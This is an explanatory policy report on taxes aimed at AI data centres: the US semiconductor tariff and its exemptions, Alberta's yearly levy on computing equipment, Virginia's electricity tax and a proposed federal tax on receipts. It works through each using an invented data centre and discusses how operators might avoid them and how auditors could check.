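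Sensible evidence for a data centre would include the purchase order, the delivery address, the utility's agreement to supply more than 100 MW and a list of serial numbers matched to racks. Assembling these documents costs little compared with a duty of $10,000 on a $40,000 accelerator. The state's extra costs are probably small too, because importers already file electronically and customs already has auditors. Properly checking how the hardware is used would cost more, because someone has to track it after it leaves the port.

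### The duty on the invented data centre

The accelerators in the example's GB200 racks are above both bands, so the duty is zero whether the racks stay in the United States or leave. The operator would owe duty only if it bought covered chips, so the table is based on $3 billion of H200 servers imported complete.

| Hardware and use | Duty |
|---|---|
| GB200 racks, any use | Nothing |
| H200 servers, re-exported to China after testing | $750 million |
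| H200 servers, used in a US data centre with more than 100 MW of new AI load | Nothing |
| H200 servers, used at a US site that misses the limit, with no other exemption | $750 million |

The annex requires more than 100 MW, and the hypothetical site is close to that limit. Its servers can draw exactly 100 MW and average 80 MW. The whole facility needs about 130 MW, but an official could question whether its cooling is "dedicated" to AI. The annex does not specify where to measure the load or whether to use the peak or the average, so $750 million depends on an unstated definition.

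The operator might also qualify as a startup, because its $1 billion in receipts is below the revenue limit. But a company loses that status if it issues more than $1 billion of ordinary debt within three years, and one that borrows to buy $3 billion of servers could easily exceed that amount. The simplest solution is to order another 1 MW of servers, which would cost about $30 million at Epoch AI's rate and raise the computing load above 100 MW.

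A duty of $750 million is more than four times the sales tax at 6%, and it could fall due in addition to it.

### The tariff in late 2026

The proclamation required the Commerce Secretary to report by 1 July 2026 on the market for chips used in US data centres, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. The government had not published a report by 27 August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

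The tariff's performance bands already exclude Blackwell and Rubin servers. If the president removed the data centre exemption but left the bands unchanged, he would collect the tariff only on H200s, MI325Xs and any other chips within the bands. Press coverage has nevertheless credited the exemption with keeping the tariff away from the AI build-out. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, says it is why $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with almost no duty paid. A 25% tariff on all of them would have come to $35.8 billion.

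The same point applies to a study Stan cites from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies. The study estimates that applying the 25% tariff to data centres would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. Losses that large are hard to imagine unless the tariff also covered the newer chips.

The second phase of the proclamation's plan is a wider tariff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that it is coming and that companies which commit to manufacturing in the United States would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The agreement with Taiwan shows how such an exemption could work. A Taiwanese firm building a plant in the United States may import chips free of tariff up to 2.5 times the plant's capacity during construction, and 1.5 times once it is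 complete, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Planned U.S. chip tariffs to tie exemptions to local production*. Officials can verify a factory far more easily than they can verify how thousands of buyers use their accelerators.

In late November, Taiwan's cabinet said the US government had still not announced the wider rates, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. Taiwan has negotiated a ceiling of 15% for chips above its quota. If that rate applied to all the invented data centre's hardware, the duty would be $450 million. On 25 November, the administration proposed separate tariffs on 14 economies. These exempt chips and servers, though technology from China could face up to 10%, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*.

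Revenue from the existing tariff has to be estimated from Nvidia's sales. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2% of its $115.8 billion in reported revenue. The Hopper generation includes both the H200 and the H100, which falls outside the bands. If every sale was an H200 and customs valued each at its selling price, the duty was $600 million. Both assumptions push the estimate up, since some of the sales could have been H100s and customs values can be well below selling prices.

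China's import restrictions limit the revenue further. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Beijing has let several internet companies take about 10,000 each and wants firms to prefer Chinese processors for running models.

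The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the quarter's licensed sales. Nvidia may have sold many of them in other quarters, or not yet booked the sales. A 25% tariff on all of them at that price would have raised $3 billion for the Treasury, even though most of the chips had not reached their users.

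On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, but gave no reason (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data centre computing in China. Unless Nvidia resumes shipments or AMD's licensed sales grow, the tariff has lost most of its intended base.

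### False claims about use

The most direct way to evade the tariff is to declare an exempt use and then use the chips for something else. An importer could claim that H200s are for a large data centre and put them in a small one, or import them for research and rent them out commercially.

Auditors can expose such a claim more easily for some exemptions than for others. They can check a claimed 100 MW load against the site's grid connection and permits, and a company's revenue against its accounts. A claim of research use is much harder to disprove, because the same servers can also do commercial work. For chips that go on to China, the government can compare licensed exports with customs records. If a company exports 50,000 H200s under licence, customs should find 50,000 on which an importer paid the duty. This check fails only if someone smuggles the chips out without a licence.

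The penalty for a false statement can be up to twice the unpaid duty if the statement was careless, up to four times the duty if it was grossly negligent, and up to the domestic value of the goods if it was fraudulent. For the invented data centre's H200 servers, a careless false statement could bring a $1.5 billion penalty on top of the $750 million owed. Employees have a reason to report fraud, because the False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. The government generally has five years to bring a penalty case, so the number of false claims can't be judged from the tariff's first year.

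### A low customs value

Importers can lawfully reduce the duty through the price they declare. Customs normally bases the duty on the price paid when the goods were sold for export to the United States. If Nvidia imports H200 servers that it bought from a contract manufacturer, the relevant price may be what Nvidia paid the manufacturer rather than what its Chinese customer will pay Nvidia. Customs adds to that price the value of any design work the buyer supplies to the manufacturer, unless the work was done in the United States.

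Chip designers have very high margins, so the difference can be large. If a designer pays $1 billion for servers and sells them to China for $3 billion, the tariff is $250 million, or 8.3% of the final price. The abandoned 15% share of revenue would have brought in $450 million. The tariff raises more than the revenue share only if the customs value exceeds 60% of the selling price.

An importer who declares less than the real price is evading the tariff. Customs can compare the declared price with invoices and bank transfers, and it can reject a price set between related companies if their relationship influenced it. Because few companies supply the covered chips, an auditor could also compare declared values with the sales those companies report to investors.

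### Chips just outside the bands

A manufacturer can escape the tariff with a small change to the product. If Nvidia slowed the H200's memory from 4,800 to 4,500 GB/s, a cut of about 6%, the chip would fall outside the first band and its buyers would avoid the 25% tariff. The MI325X is even closer to a threshold. Its TPP is about 20,920 and the second band starts above 20,800, so AMD would need to rate it only 0.6% lower. The annex relies on the performance that the maker advertises, so the figures on the data sheet help determine whether a chip is taxed.

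Independent testing could show that a chip runs faster than its data sheet claims, but selling a chip that is actually slower is lawful avoidance. The president can respond by redrawing the bands by proclamation. A levy on all performance above a threshold, or one that rose gradually with performance, would reduce the gain from making a chip slower.

Buyers can also choose a weaker product. CNA reported that Chinese technology companies ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Export controls and Beijing's restrictions probably explain those orders better than the tariff does. The orders are worth more than fourteen times the latest quarter's licensed Hopper sales, and the United States collects nothing on cards shipped directly from Asia to China.

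### Shipments that never formally enter

An H200 shipped from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia incurs no US tariff, because it never reaches a US port. The testing condition prevents sellers from avoiding the tariff this way on sales to China, provided that they apply for a licence.

However, chips brought onto US soil may still avoid the duty, which applies to goods "entered for consumption", the customs term for releasing them into the domestic market. On a literal reading, a firm could admit H200s to a foreign trade zone, have them tested there and export them without making that entry. Privileged foreign status would fix the rate at 25%, but the firm would owe no duty. Chapter 98 of the tariff schedule also lets firms import goods temporarily for testing, under a bond and without duty, and the customs guidance keeps that chapter's provisions available for covered chips.

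Financial Express, citing Reuters, nevertheless lists the 25% among the conditions for H200 exports. The Commerce Department could enforce it by refusing a licence to any exporter that cannot show a customs receipt. That would make payment a condition of the licence, and the exporter could argue that the tariff was a fee that the export control statute forbids.

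## Alberta's yearly levy on data centre computing equipment

Alberta charges the operators of large data centres a yearly levy on all their computing equipment for as long as they keep it, whereas the US tariff is charged once, at the border, on a few accelerator models. The operator calculates the levy from the servers' cost and age and how much of the site's electricity came from the public grid. At the top rate, the hypothetical data centre would owe $27 million a year while its servers were new.

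### Equipment or electricity

Data centres pay little corporate tax in Alberta under current rules, according to the Government of Alberta's *Levy Administration Technical Discussion* (2025). Alberta also lacks the sales and property taxes that other governments collect on servers. Its municipalities can tax a data centre's land, building and chillers, but not the computing equipment, which is most of the value (Alberta Municipalities, *What property tax is generated from a data centre?*).

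In July and August 2025, the province consulted operators, developers, municipalities and the electricity industry on two options, a levy on the value of computing equipment and a levy on data centres' electricity use. The Government of Alberta's *Data centre levy engagement* (2025) also raised the idea of a lower levy for operators that gave computing time to Alberta organisations. The province chose the equipment levy, and the statute has no discount for donated computing time.

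Mondaq's *Alberta confirms new AI data centre levy* gives early revenue as a reason for basing the levy on equipment. An operator buys servers before customers fill them, so an equipment levy raises money while electricity use and profits are still low. But the amount does not fall if customers leave. An electricity levy would have to be about $39 per megawatt-hour to raise $27 million from the hypothetical data centre, whose servers use 700,000 megawatt-hours a year.

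The finance minister, Nate Horner, said that data centres should pay "their share for the infrastructure and services that support them" (Calgary.tech, 2025). Under the statute, the levy is a tax rather than the cost-recovery charge his words suggest, and the consultation excluded discussion of how the province would spend the money. The province therefore does not have to show that the rate matches any public cost.

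### The 75-megawatt threshold

Alberta's *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)*, known as Bill 12, added the levy to the Alberta Corporate Tax Act as Part 9.1. The levy applies to data centres whose electricity capacity reaches 75 MW at any time in the calendar year. Part 9.1 lets the cabinet define "electricity capacity" by regulation but does not define it, so an operator near the threshold could dispute whether cooling counts. The invented data centre exceeds the threshold either way, with 100 MW of servers and about 130 MW in total.

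An operator that reaches the 75 MW threshold owes the levy on all its equipment, not just the equipment above the threshold. If a new site has $30 million of hardware per megawatt, it would owe about $20 million a year at the top rate with 75 MW of capacity, but nothing with 74 MW.

All of an operator's data centres in the province count together, along with those of any operator with which it does not deal at arm's length. Part 9.1 uses the arm's-length test from federal income tax law, which always treats related companies as not dealing at arm's length and can treat unrelated companies the same way, depending on the facts. A company with a 74 MW data centre near Edmonton and a 1 MW one in Calgary would owe the levy on both.

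Operators owe no levy on equipment that belongs to a First Nations band, or to a person with status under the federal Indian Act, if it is on a reserve or one of two other named sites. On that wording, a band could lease servers on its reserve to a technology company, and neither would owe the levy.

### Landlords and tenants

Part 9.1 defines the operator as whoever has lawful possession of the equipment. The operator owes the levy and files the return, so a company that leases its servers from a bank does both. In a co-location building, each tenant pays the levy on its own servers, and the landlord pays it only on its own computing equipment, such as shared network switches.

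The size of the building determines whether its tenants owe the levy. Mondaq's *Powering The Cloud*, a law firm's analysis from January 2026, gives the example of a tenant that owes the levy even though it uses only 10 MW in a 100 MW building. If that tenant had a tenth of the hypothetical data centre's hardware, it would owe $2.7 million a year, but it would owe nothing if it were in a 10 MW building of its own and had no other sites.

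A landlord's other buildings can also affect whether its tenants owe the levy. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Data centre firms want clarity on Alberta’s ‘surprise’ AI infrastructure levy* that the co-location firm eStruxture had two data centres in Calgary and was building a third of 90 MW. Once the third opens, the aggregation rule appears to make even small tenants in the two older buildings subject to the levy.

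Part 9.1 is less clear about how a rented hall affects a tenant's other sites. If a tenant's data centre is in a co-location building, the tenant's total includes the capacity of the "part" of the building in which the data centre is located. Mondaq reads this as the capacity of the whole facility, which makes the tenant's other sites more likely to exceed the threshold. A narrower reading would count only the tenant's own hall, including its cooling and other overheads. Suppose a tenant has a 60 MW site elsewhere and 10 MW of servers in the 100 MW building. Under the narrower reading, its total is about 73 MW and it would owe nothing on the 60 MW site. Under Mondaq's reading, the total is 160 MW and it would owe the levy on that site as well.

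### Which equipment counts, and when

The levy under Part 9.1 covers all movable equipment that processes, stores or transmits digital information, so the law doesn't need to define an AI accelerator. It also covers racks, cables, network switches, rack-level cooling and power units, and the firmware that the machines need to run. It excludes equipment that municipalities can assess for property tax, such as a chiller serving the whole building, but applies to the cold plates inside a server. It also excludes separately licensed software, which leaves room to shift part of the price from hardware to software.

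For equipment the operator bought, the cost is normally its capital cost in the operator's accounts. If a related company sold the equipment below market value, the operator must use the market value instead. For leased equipment, the cost is the market value at the time of the lease.

Only equipment that is "available for use" on 31 December counts toward the levy. The term comes from federal income tax law, and Part 9.1 adapts it for leases. Leased servers become available when the operator first earns income with them, when the supplier has delivered them in working order, or on 1 January of the year after the lease, whichever comes first. An operator therefore cannot postpone the levy indefinitely by leaving leased servers unused.

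### The formula

The yearly levy is:

Levy = (E + F) × R

E is 45% of the cost of equipment less than four years old, and F is 15% of the cost of older equipment. R is the rate, which depends on the site's electricity and cannot exceed 2%.

Under the Act, a server's age starts at one. Servers that became available in 2026 have an age of one at the end of that year and four at the end of 2029. The percentage therefore drops from 45% to 15% in the fourth levy year, as in Mondaq's worked example. Servers installed on 30 December 2026 would get the lower percentage when they were three years and one day old.

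| Levy year | Share of cost counted | Levy at 2% | Levy at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 45% | $27 million | $13.5 million |
| 2027 | 45% | $27 million | $13.5 million |
| 2028 | 45% | $27 million | $13.5 million |
| 2029 | 15% | $9 million | $4.5 million |
| 2030 | 15% | $9 million | $4.5 million |
| Total | | $99 million | $49.5 million |

At the top rate, the hypothetical data centre would owe 0.9% of the purchase price a year, or $450 per accelerator, for the first three years and 0.3% a year after that. The five-year total would be 3.3% of the price. A 6% US sales tax on the same servers would be $180 million at purchase. The Alberta levy would reach that sum only if the operator kept the servers for 14 years.

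Cost weighted by age is an easy base to administer because the price is on an invoice and nobody has to appraise used servers each year. Part 9.1 uses a more detailed scale for second-hand equipment, valuing it at 75% of cost at age one, 45% at age two and 15% from age three. These percentages average 45%, so over the first three years the operator pays the same total as under a levy on this declining value, but in equal instalments instead of shrinking ones.

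However, the base does not change with market prices. Even if a shortage kept four-year-old accelerators at 60% of their original price, they would be counted at only 15%, and two-year-old ones would be counted at 45% even if a new generation had made them almost worthless. Replacing old servers triples the levy in the example, from $9 million to $27 million, but an extra $18 million a year is unlikely to stop an operator from placing a $3 billion order.

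### How electricity sets the rate

The formula for the rate is:

R = ((G − N) / T × 2%) + (N / T × 1%)

T is all the electricity the site received during the year, including power it generated itself, and G is the part that came from the grid. N is the part of G that the operator matched with new generating capacity, either under a contract with a power producer or from its own new plant that delivers through the grid. The rate is therefore 2% for ordinary grid electricity, 1% for electricity from new capacity delivered through the grid, and 0% for electricity that never passes through the grid.

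The government introduced Bill 12 with this formula. A committee amendment in the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Amendments to Bill 12* (2025) set a minimum rate of 1% but exempted sites with no direct or indirect grid connection at any time in the year. The legislature agreed to the amendment on 9 December 2025, and Bill 12 received Royal Assent two days later. In March 2026 Bill 17, the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Fiscal Measures Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (2026), restored the original formula and repealed the exemption. Both changes took effect from 1 January 2026, so the 1% minimum never applied to a completed levy year.

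| Electricity supply | Rate under the December 2025 text | Rate since Bill 17 | Yearly levy on the new servers now |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the grid, no new capacity | 2% | 2% | $27 million |
| All through the grid, matched by new capacity | 1% | 1% | $13.5 million |
| Half generated on site, half ordinary grid power | 1.5% | 1% | $13.5 million |
| All generated on site, with an unused grid connection | 1% | 0% | Nothing |
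| All generated on site, no connection | Exempt | 0% | Nothing |

Bill 17 matters most to sites that generate their own power and keep a grid connection as backup. Under the December text, the hypothetical data centre would have owed $13.5 million a year for a connection it never used. The Government of Alberta's *Bill 17 Fiscal Measures Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (2026) explains that the rate now depends on a site's consumption of public electricity, not on its connection. Some backup use incurs no levy, because the operator rounds R to the nearest tenth of a percent. A site that takes less than 2.5% of its yearly electricity from the grid, or about nine days' supply, has a rate of zero.

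Many published accounts describe earlier versions of the levy. *Alberta Advances Regulatory Changes to Facilitate Data Centre Development* (Ignasiak, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a levy on grid-connected projects, and Mondaq gives a range of 1% to 2%. The amended Act also applies the levy to off-grid sites of 75 MW or more, but at a rate of zero.

RMA (2026), the association of Alberta's rural municipalities, warned that the change could leave communities without the new grid-connected power stations they expected if operators build plants that serve only their own servers.

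### Start date, returns and payment

Published accounts disagree on when the levy starts. A Rural Municipalities of Alberta notice on the province's August 2025 announcement gave 31 December 2026, while Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta budget includes data centre levy, cybersecurity spending* (2026) gave 2028. Part 9.1 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first levy year is 2026. Operators count their equipment on the last day of the year, so no one could owe anything before 31 December 2026. They must file the return and pay by the end of the fourteenth month after the levy year, which is 29 February 2028 for the 2026 levy.

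The long delay is worth something to operators. At 8% interest, holding $27 million for 14 months is worth about $2.5 million.

The province's budget forecasts C$102 million from the levy, according to Taproot Edmonton. At C$1.40 to the US dollar, the hypothetical data centre's hardware would cost C$4.2 billion and the levy would be C$38 million a year. Three such sites at the top rate would therefore raise more than the forecast amount. The forecast depends on construction schedules, because few data centres in Alberta exceeded 75 MW when the province announced the levy.

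Each operator files its own return under the Act that governs corporate income tax, so the province can use its existing procedures for assessments, objections and collection. Administration costs little because there are few large sites, although a co-location building can add dozens of tenants. The minister can also demand a return from an operator that claims to owe nothing.

An operator that files late owes a penalty of 5% of the unpaid levy plus 1% for each full month, up to 12 months. The maximum penalty on an unpaid levy of $27 million is $4.6 million, plus interest. For a false statement made knowingly or through gross negligence, the penalty is half the understated levy. If the operator of the hypothetical data centre hid 3,000 of its 60,000 accelerators, it would save $1.35 million a year and risk a penalty of $675,000 on top of the levy. Leaving aside interest, prosecution and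 damage to its reputation, the operator would profit on average from hiding them unless the chance of detection exceeded two in three. US customs penalties for fraud are a much stronger deterrent.

Operators can also negotiate a different payment schedule. In September 2025, according to Calgary.tech, the government was considering predictable yearly payments and a deferral for companies still building. Part 9.1 now lets the minister sign agreements of up to 25 years that change the yearly amounts and due dates. The total must be at least what the formula would have produced under the law in force at signing, so an agreement also protects the operator from later rate increases.

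That minimum does not include interest. If the hypothetical data centre paid all $99 million for five levy years at the end of the fifth year, instead of paying each year's levy at the end of that year, the delay would be worth about $15 million at 8% interest. The parties must also predict how many servers the operator will buy over 25 years, or include a correction for purchases that differ from the forecast.

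### The credit against corporate income tax

The Government of Alberta's *Bill 12 Financial Statutes Amendment Act (No. 2), 2025* (2025) describes the levy as deductible from a company's Alberta corporate income tax, which is far more generous than a deduction from taxable income. If the company owes less tax than it has paid in levy, it can carry the difference forward for seven taxation years, but it cannot get a refund.

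Alberta's general corporate tax rate is 8%, so a company needs about $338 million of taxable income to use a $27 million credit in one year. If the operator of the invented data centre had $150 million of taxable income a year, it would owe $12 million in annual tax before the credit. Over five years, its levy would total $99 million and its tax $60 million, so the credit would cancel the tax and $39 million would remain unused. If the operator then bought new servers at the same price, unused credits would keep building up until the oldest began to expire.

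A company with steady profits pays roughly the larger of its levy and its income tax, so the levy works like a minimum tax. The levy doesn't increase what a very profitable operator pays, except through differences in timing.

Many operators will make too little taxable profit to use the credit. Canada lets companies deduct the cost of new computing equipment quickly, as Mondaq explains, and an operator that keeps buying servers can report tax losses for years. Its credits may then expire, leaving it to bear the cost of the levy. A group also cannot transfer the credit from a loss-making data centre subsidiary that paid the levy to a profitable Alberta business, though the Act preserves the credit if the two companies merge.

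### Profits moved abroad

Technology minister Nate Glubish defended the levy in the legislature on 30 November 2026, saying that foreign companies could move their profits elsewhere. He argued that companies that pay no corporate income tax in Alberta will pay the levy instead, according to Palliser Post's *Alberta minister defends data centre levy as opposition raises cost concerns* (2026).

The argument is sound for a company that sells computing to its own parent. Suppose a foreign group's Alberta subsidiary runs the hypothetical data centre at a cost of $850 million a year and charges the parent that cost plus 5%. The subsidiary reports a profit of $42.5 million and owes $3.4 million in provincial tax, even if the parent earns far more from the computing. With the levy, the subsidiary pays $27 million in total. The group can choose where to report profits much more easily than it can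 change what it paid an unrelated supplier for servers. If it buys servers from an affiliate at a low price, the market-value rule applies.

But the levy treats a company that moves profits abroad the same as a new company that is really losing money. The new company pays the levy with borrowed money or its owners' capital, and may never earn enough to use the credit.

Industry executives objected as soon as the province announced the levy. Todd Coleman, eStruxture's chief executive, told Hemmadi that the levy came as a surprise after a short consultation and could make customers delay projects. eStruxture's tenants would owe the levy on their own hardware, which could reduce demand for space in its buildings. Amazon's cloud business and Sovereign Digital Infrastructure, which plans a site with its own gas plant, asked for more detail.

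In the legislature, opposition politician Peter Guthrie objected mostly to the data centres themselves, citing water use, noise, utility costs, property values and the small number of jobs. He also asked how the government would ensure that deals did not favour insiders. A levy on servers does little to reduce noise or water use. His question about insiders is more relevant to the 25-year agreements, since the minister negotiates each one separately.

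There is little evidence yet that the levy has deterred investment. Meta is building a data centre worth more than $13 billion in Sturgeon County, with its own generation and a grid connection, according to the Government of Alberta's *AI Data Centres in Alberta*. This shows only that the levy did not stop Meta. The shortage of grid power probably limits construction more. Mondaq reports that in September 2025 developers had requested more than 20,000 MW from a grid that could take about 1,200 MW of new large loads in the near term. Losing some applicants would therefore hardly reduce what gets built on the grid. Developers outside the queue who supply their own power can reduce their levy rate to zero. Glubish wanted this incentive. He told CTV News, in *Alberta government proposes levy on AI data centres*, that the government wished to encourage projects that bring their own power.

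### Splitting sites and moving servers

An operator cannot stay below 75 MW by dividing a site between subsidiaries, because the aggregation rule adds their capacity together. Division works only between independent companies. If two unrelated landlords each owned a 50 MW building and had no other sites, small tenants in both would owe nothing. A cloud company that rented both buildings would still owe the levy, because its halls would total 100 MW.

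Because only equipment present at the end of the year counts, an operator could also move servers out of Alberta in December and bring them back in January. Mondaq notes that Part 9.1 does not specify when equipment stops being available for use, but infers that this depends on whether the operator still lawfully possesses the equipment and whether it still works. On that reading, an unplugged rack would probably count, but one sold before 31 December would not.

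Moving the hypothetical data centre's servers away over the new year would make little sense. The centre earns about $2.7 million a day, so ten days of downtime would cost as much as the levy, before counting transport or damage. Timing a purchase or final sale is easier. Starting new servers on 2 January instead of 30 December postpones the first $27 million levy payment by a year, and selling old servers in December instead of January avoids a final $9 million payment.

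### Second-hand and leased servers

A buyer of used servers must calculate its cost by dividing the resale price by the 75%, 45% or 15% on the second-hand scale, which approximates what the equipment cost new. This estimate is reasonable only when resale prices fall as fast as the scale assumes.

Suppose a server costs $100,000 in 2026 and sells for $50,000 in mid-2028. It counts as three years old, so the buyer divides $50,000 by 15% and gets a notional cost of about $333,000. At the top rate, the buyer would owe $3,000 for 2028, compared with $900 for the original owner. The minister can substitute a more reasonable figure, but the buyer would depend on the minister's discretion.

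A sale and leaseback might reduce the levy instead. If the operator of the invented data centre sold its one-year-old servers to a bank for 60% of their original price and leased them back, their cost, on a literal reading, would become $1.8 billion, their value when the lease began. The second-hand rule would not apply, since nobody else had used them, and the levy would fall from $27 million to $16.2 million. The province could challenge such a deal under the Act's general anti-avoidance rule, section 72.1, which also covers the levy.

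### Claims about self-supplied power

Operators have a reason to overstate how much electricity they generate themselves, because self-supply can cut the levy rate from 2% to zero. The grid company meters what a site takes from the grid, but the site's total use also includes electricity from the operator's own plant. If the hypothetical data centre generates half its electricity, its rate is 1%. Reporting twice its actual generation would lower its apparent grid share to a third and its rate to 0.7%, saving $4 million a year. An auditor could check the reported generation against the plant's gas bills.

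Claims about new capacity are harder to check. Capacity counts only if it exceeds what the producer would have had without the agreement. A power company that already planned to build a plant could sign a contract with a data centre and describe the plant as additional. The lower rate would save the hypothetical data centre $13.5 million a year. The formula also compares yearly totals, so a solar farm's summer output can offset grid power that the servers used on winter nights.

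Bill 17 removed the words "directly or indirectly" from the definition of grid electricity. An operator might therefore argue that power it received through a neighbour's private lines did not come from the grid. The deleted words would have ruled out that argument. The government wanted a rate based on actual use of public electricity, so it would probably still reject the argument.

Bill 42, introduced in November 2026, would make such arrangements more common by letting large data centres with on-site plants both supply themselves and export power (McCarthy Tétrault, *System Reboot*, 2026). Exports do not reduce the grid electricity that a site counts for the levy. But an operator that exports in the afternoon and imports at night might claim the exports as its own new generation, which would lower the rate on the imports from 2% to 1%.

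### The exclusion for cryptocurrency mining

Part 9.1 covers cryptocurrency mining as well as AI, but it lets the cabinet retroactively change the rules for sites where mining takes place. On 26 November 2026 the province approved a regulation, backdated to 1 January 2026, that excludes equipment used only for mining from the levy calculation. To qualify, each item must have been used for mining in at least one relevant period of the year and for no other computing in any relevant period, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta excludes qualifying cryptocurrency mining equipment from data centre levy calculations* (2026).

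The mining exclusion is an end-use exemption. Specialised mining machines cannot train AI models, so their use is easy to establish. GPUs can do both, and a GPU that mined for most of the year but ran an AI model for part of it would lose the exclusion for the whole year. An honest operator has no reason to switch its accelerators to mining. The invented data centre would save $27 million in levy by switching but give up $1 billion in receipts.

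Falsely reporting that GPUs were mining costs the operator much less, because it can still rent them out for AI. An auditor could check the report against customer invoices and against payments from the mining network, which a real miner would have received.

The exclusion applies to individual mining machines, but the 75 MW threshold is based on the power capacity of the whole site. An operator with 60 MW of mining machines and 20 MW of AI servers at one site might therefore still owe the levy on the AI servers, unless the regulation also excludes mining machines from the capacity test. If the operator moved the mining machines to an unrelated company's site, the remaining 20 MW would be well below the threshold.

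## Charging electricity or receipts instead of hardware

Alberta's levy depends on the cost and age of servers, so operators have to keep a list of them and the province has to audit it. Since July 2026, Virginia has taxed the electricity that data centres use. Senator Ron Wyden has drafted a federal tax on their receipts. Both taxes can draw on existing records, namely utilities' meter readings and companies' invoices. But an electricity bill reveals little about the hardware used, and a company that runs its own machines for its own products doesn't invoice anyone for the computing, so it has no receipts from it to tax.

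### Virginia's tax on kilowatt-hours

Virginia's tax was the compromise that kept the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. The legislature approved the tax on 22 June 2026. The rate is $0.011 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) from 1 July 2026 to 1 July 2028.

The tax exempts facilities whose primary function is to provide internet access or communication services. National Law Review infers that AI is the main target, but the wording is much broader and appears to cover even a building full of servers that only store company files.

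The utility adds the tax to the data centre's bill and sends the money each month to the State Corporation Commission, which regulates Virginia's utilities. An operator that generates its own electricity files its own return every quarter. Wind and solar power get no exemption, so building a power plant on site does not remove the charge, although it can in Alberta.

The servers in the invented data centre use 700.8 million kWh a year, so the tax on them would be about $7.7 million, or $128 per accelerator. The utility's meter also records cooling and other overheads, so if the whole site draws 1.3 times as much as its servers, the bill is $10 million. Virginia's minimum sales tax of 5.3% on $3 billion of servers would be $159 million, or about 16 years of the electricity tax. The compromise therefore saved a new data centre a lot of money. It was less favourable to an existing one, which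 pays the electricity tax at once, whereas repeal would have cost it nothing until it bought new equipment.

If the tax raises more than $600 million in a fiscal year, the state returns the excess through the utilities, in proportion to each customer's consumption. In National Law Review's example, the state collects $650 million and returns $50 million, and a data centre that accounted for 1% of the tax gets $500,000 back. At 1.1 cents per kWh, the tax raises $600 million when consumption reaches about 54.5 billion kWh a year, an average load of 6,200 megawatts. Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026) gives expected revenue of $1.2 billion over two years, which equals the $600 million limit for both years combined.

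Above the limit, Virginia in effect divides a fixed $600 million tax bill among its data centres. If they used 70 billion kWh in total, the effective rate would be 0.86 cents per kWh and the tax on the invented data centre's servers would fall to $6 million. An operator that under-reported its consumption would then reduce other operators' refunds rather than the state's revenue, so the state would have little financial reason to audit it. In a co-location building, the refund goes to whoever holds the utility account, usually the landlord. Tenants who paid the tax through their rent get a share only if their leases provide for it.

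### What a meter records

The operator writes its own asset ledger, and many entries require judgement, such as whether an item counts as computing equipment, when its use began and whether a price between two affiliates was fair. An electricity meter gives a single reading. The utility loses money if that reading is too low and the customer does if it is too high, so both have a reason to check it. Tampering is also hard to hide on a 100-megawatt connection, because the utility can compare the reading with the electricity its substation sends to the site.

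Electricity that an operator generates itself has no such second party. If the invented data centre supplied half of its servers' electricity and reported only half of that, it would evade $1.9 million a year. The commission could check the return against fuel purchases, but not if the electricity came from a solar farm. The budget also directs the commission to collect information on data centres' energy use.

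Virginia's Senate had earlier proposed a charge of $35 to $45 per kilowatt of backup generators, with the lowest rate for the cleanest models, according to Mountain Media News' *Senate budget proposal keeps data center sales tax exemption, adds new tax*. The charge would have been based on the capacity in each site's air permit, so generators that almost never run would have counted in full. Officials could have read that figure from the permit without needing a meter, but operators could have cut their bills by seeking permits for fewer generators. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* reported revenue estimates of $582 million in fiscal 2027 and $1.2 billion in fiscal 2028, much more than the electricity tax can raise.

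Electricity use is a poor measure of computing. An Nvidia server with eight H100 accelerators draws up to about 10 kilowatts, and by the performance measure in the US chip tariff it does roughly half as much computing per kilowatt as a GB200 rack. The H100 server's owner therefore pays almost twice as much electricity tax for the same work. A meter also doesn't measure the value of what the electricity is used for. The invented data centre earns about $1.43 per kWh, so a tax of 1.1 cents per kWh takes 0.8% of its receipts. A business that earned 10 cents per kWh, as a cryptocurrency miner might, would lose 11%. Governments also can't use electricity bills alone to find out who owns accelerators, because a bill shows only that somebody at the address is using a lot of power.

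Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has proposed a similar federal tax in the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*. It would charge 1 cent per kWh at data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The invented data centre would owe $7 million a year for its servers. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kWh of taxed electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used that much in 2023, so the forecast probably leaves out several years of growth.

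### Wyden's tax on receipts

Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee and is due to chair it in the Congress that opens in January 2027. In August 2026 his staff on the committee published a white paper, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, which called for an excise tax on the gross receipts of data centres in the United States at a "low single-digit rate". If the rate were 3%, the invented data centre would owe $30 million a year.

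The white paper would exempt internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments of companies that do not sell AI or cloud services, and small local operators that do not sell to hyperscalers. The Tax Foundation objected that the paper did not define "internet infrastructure" or "small local data center operators".

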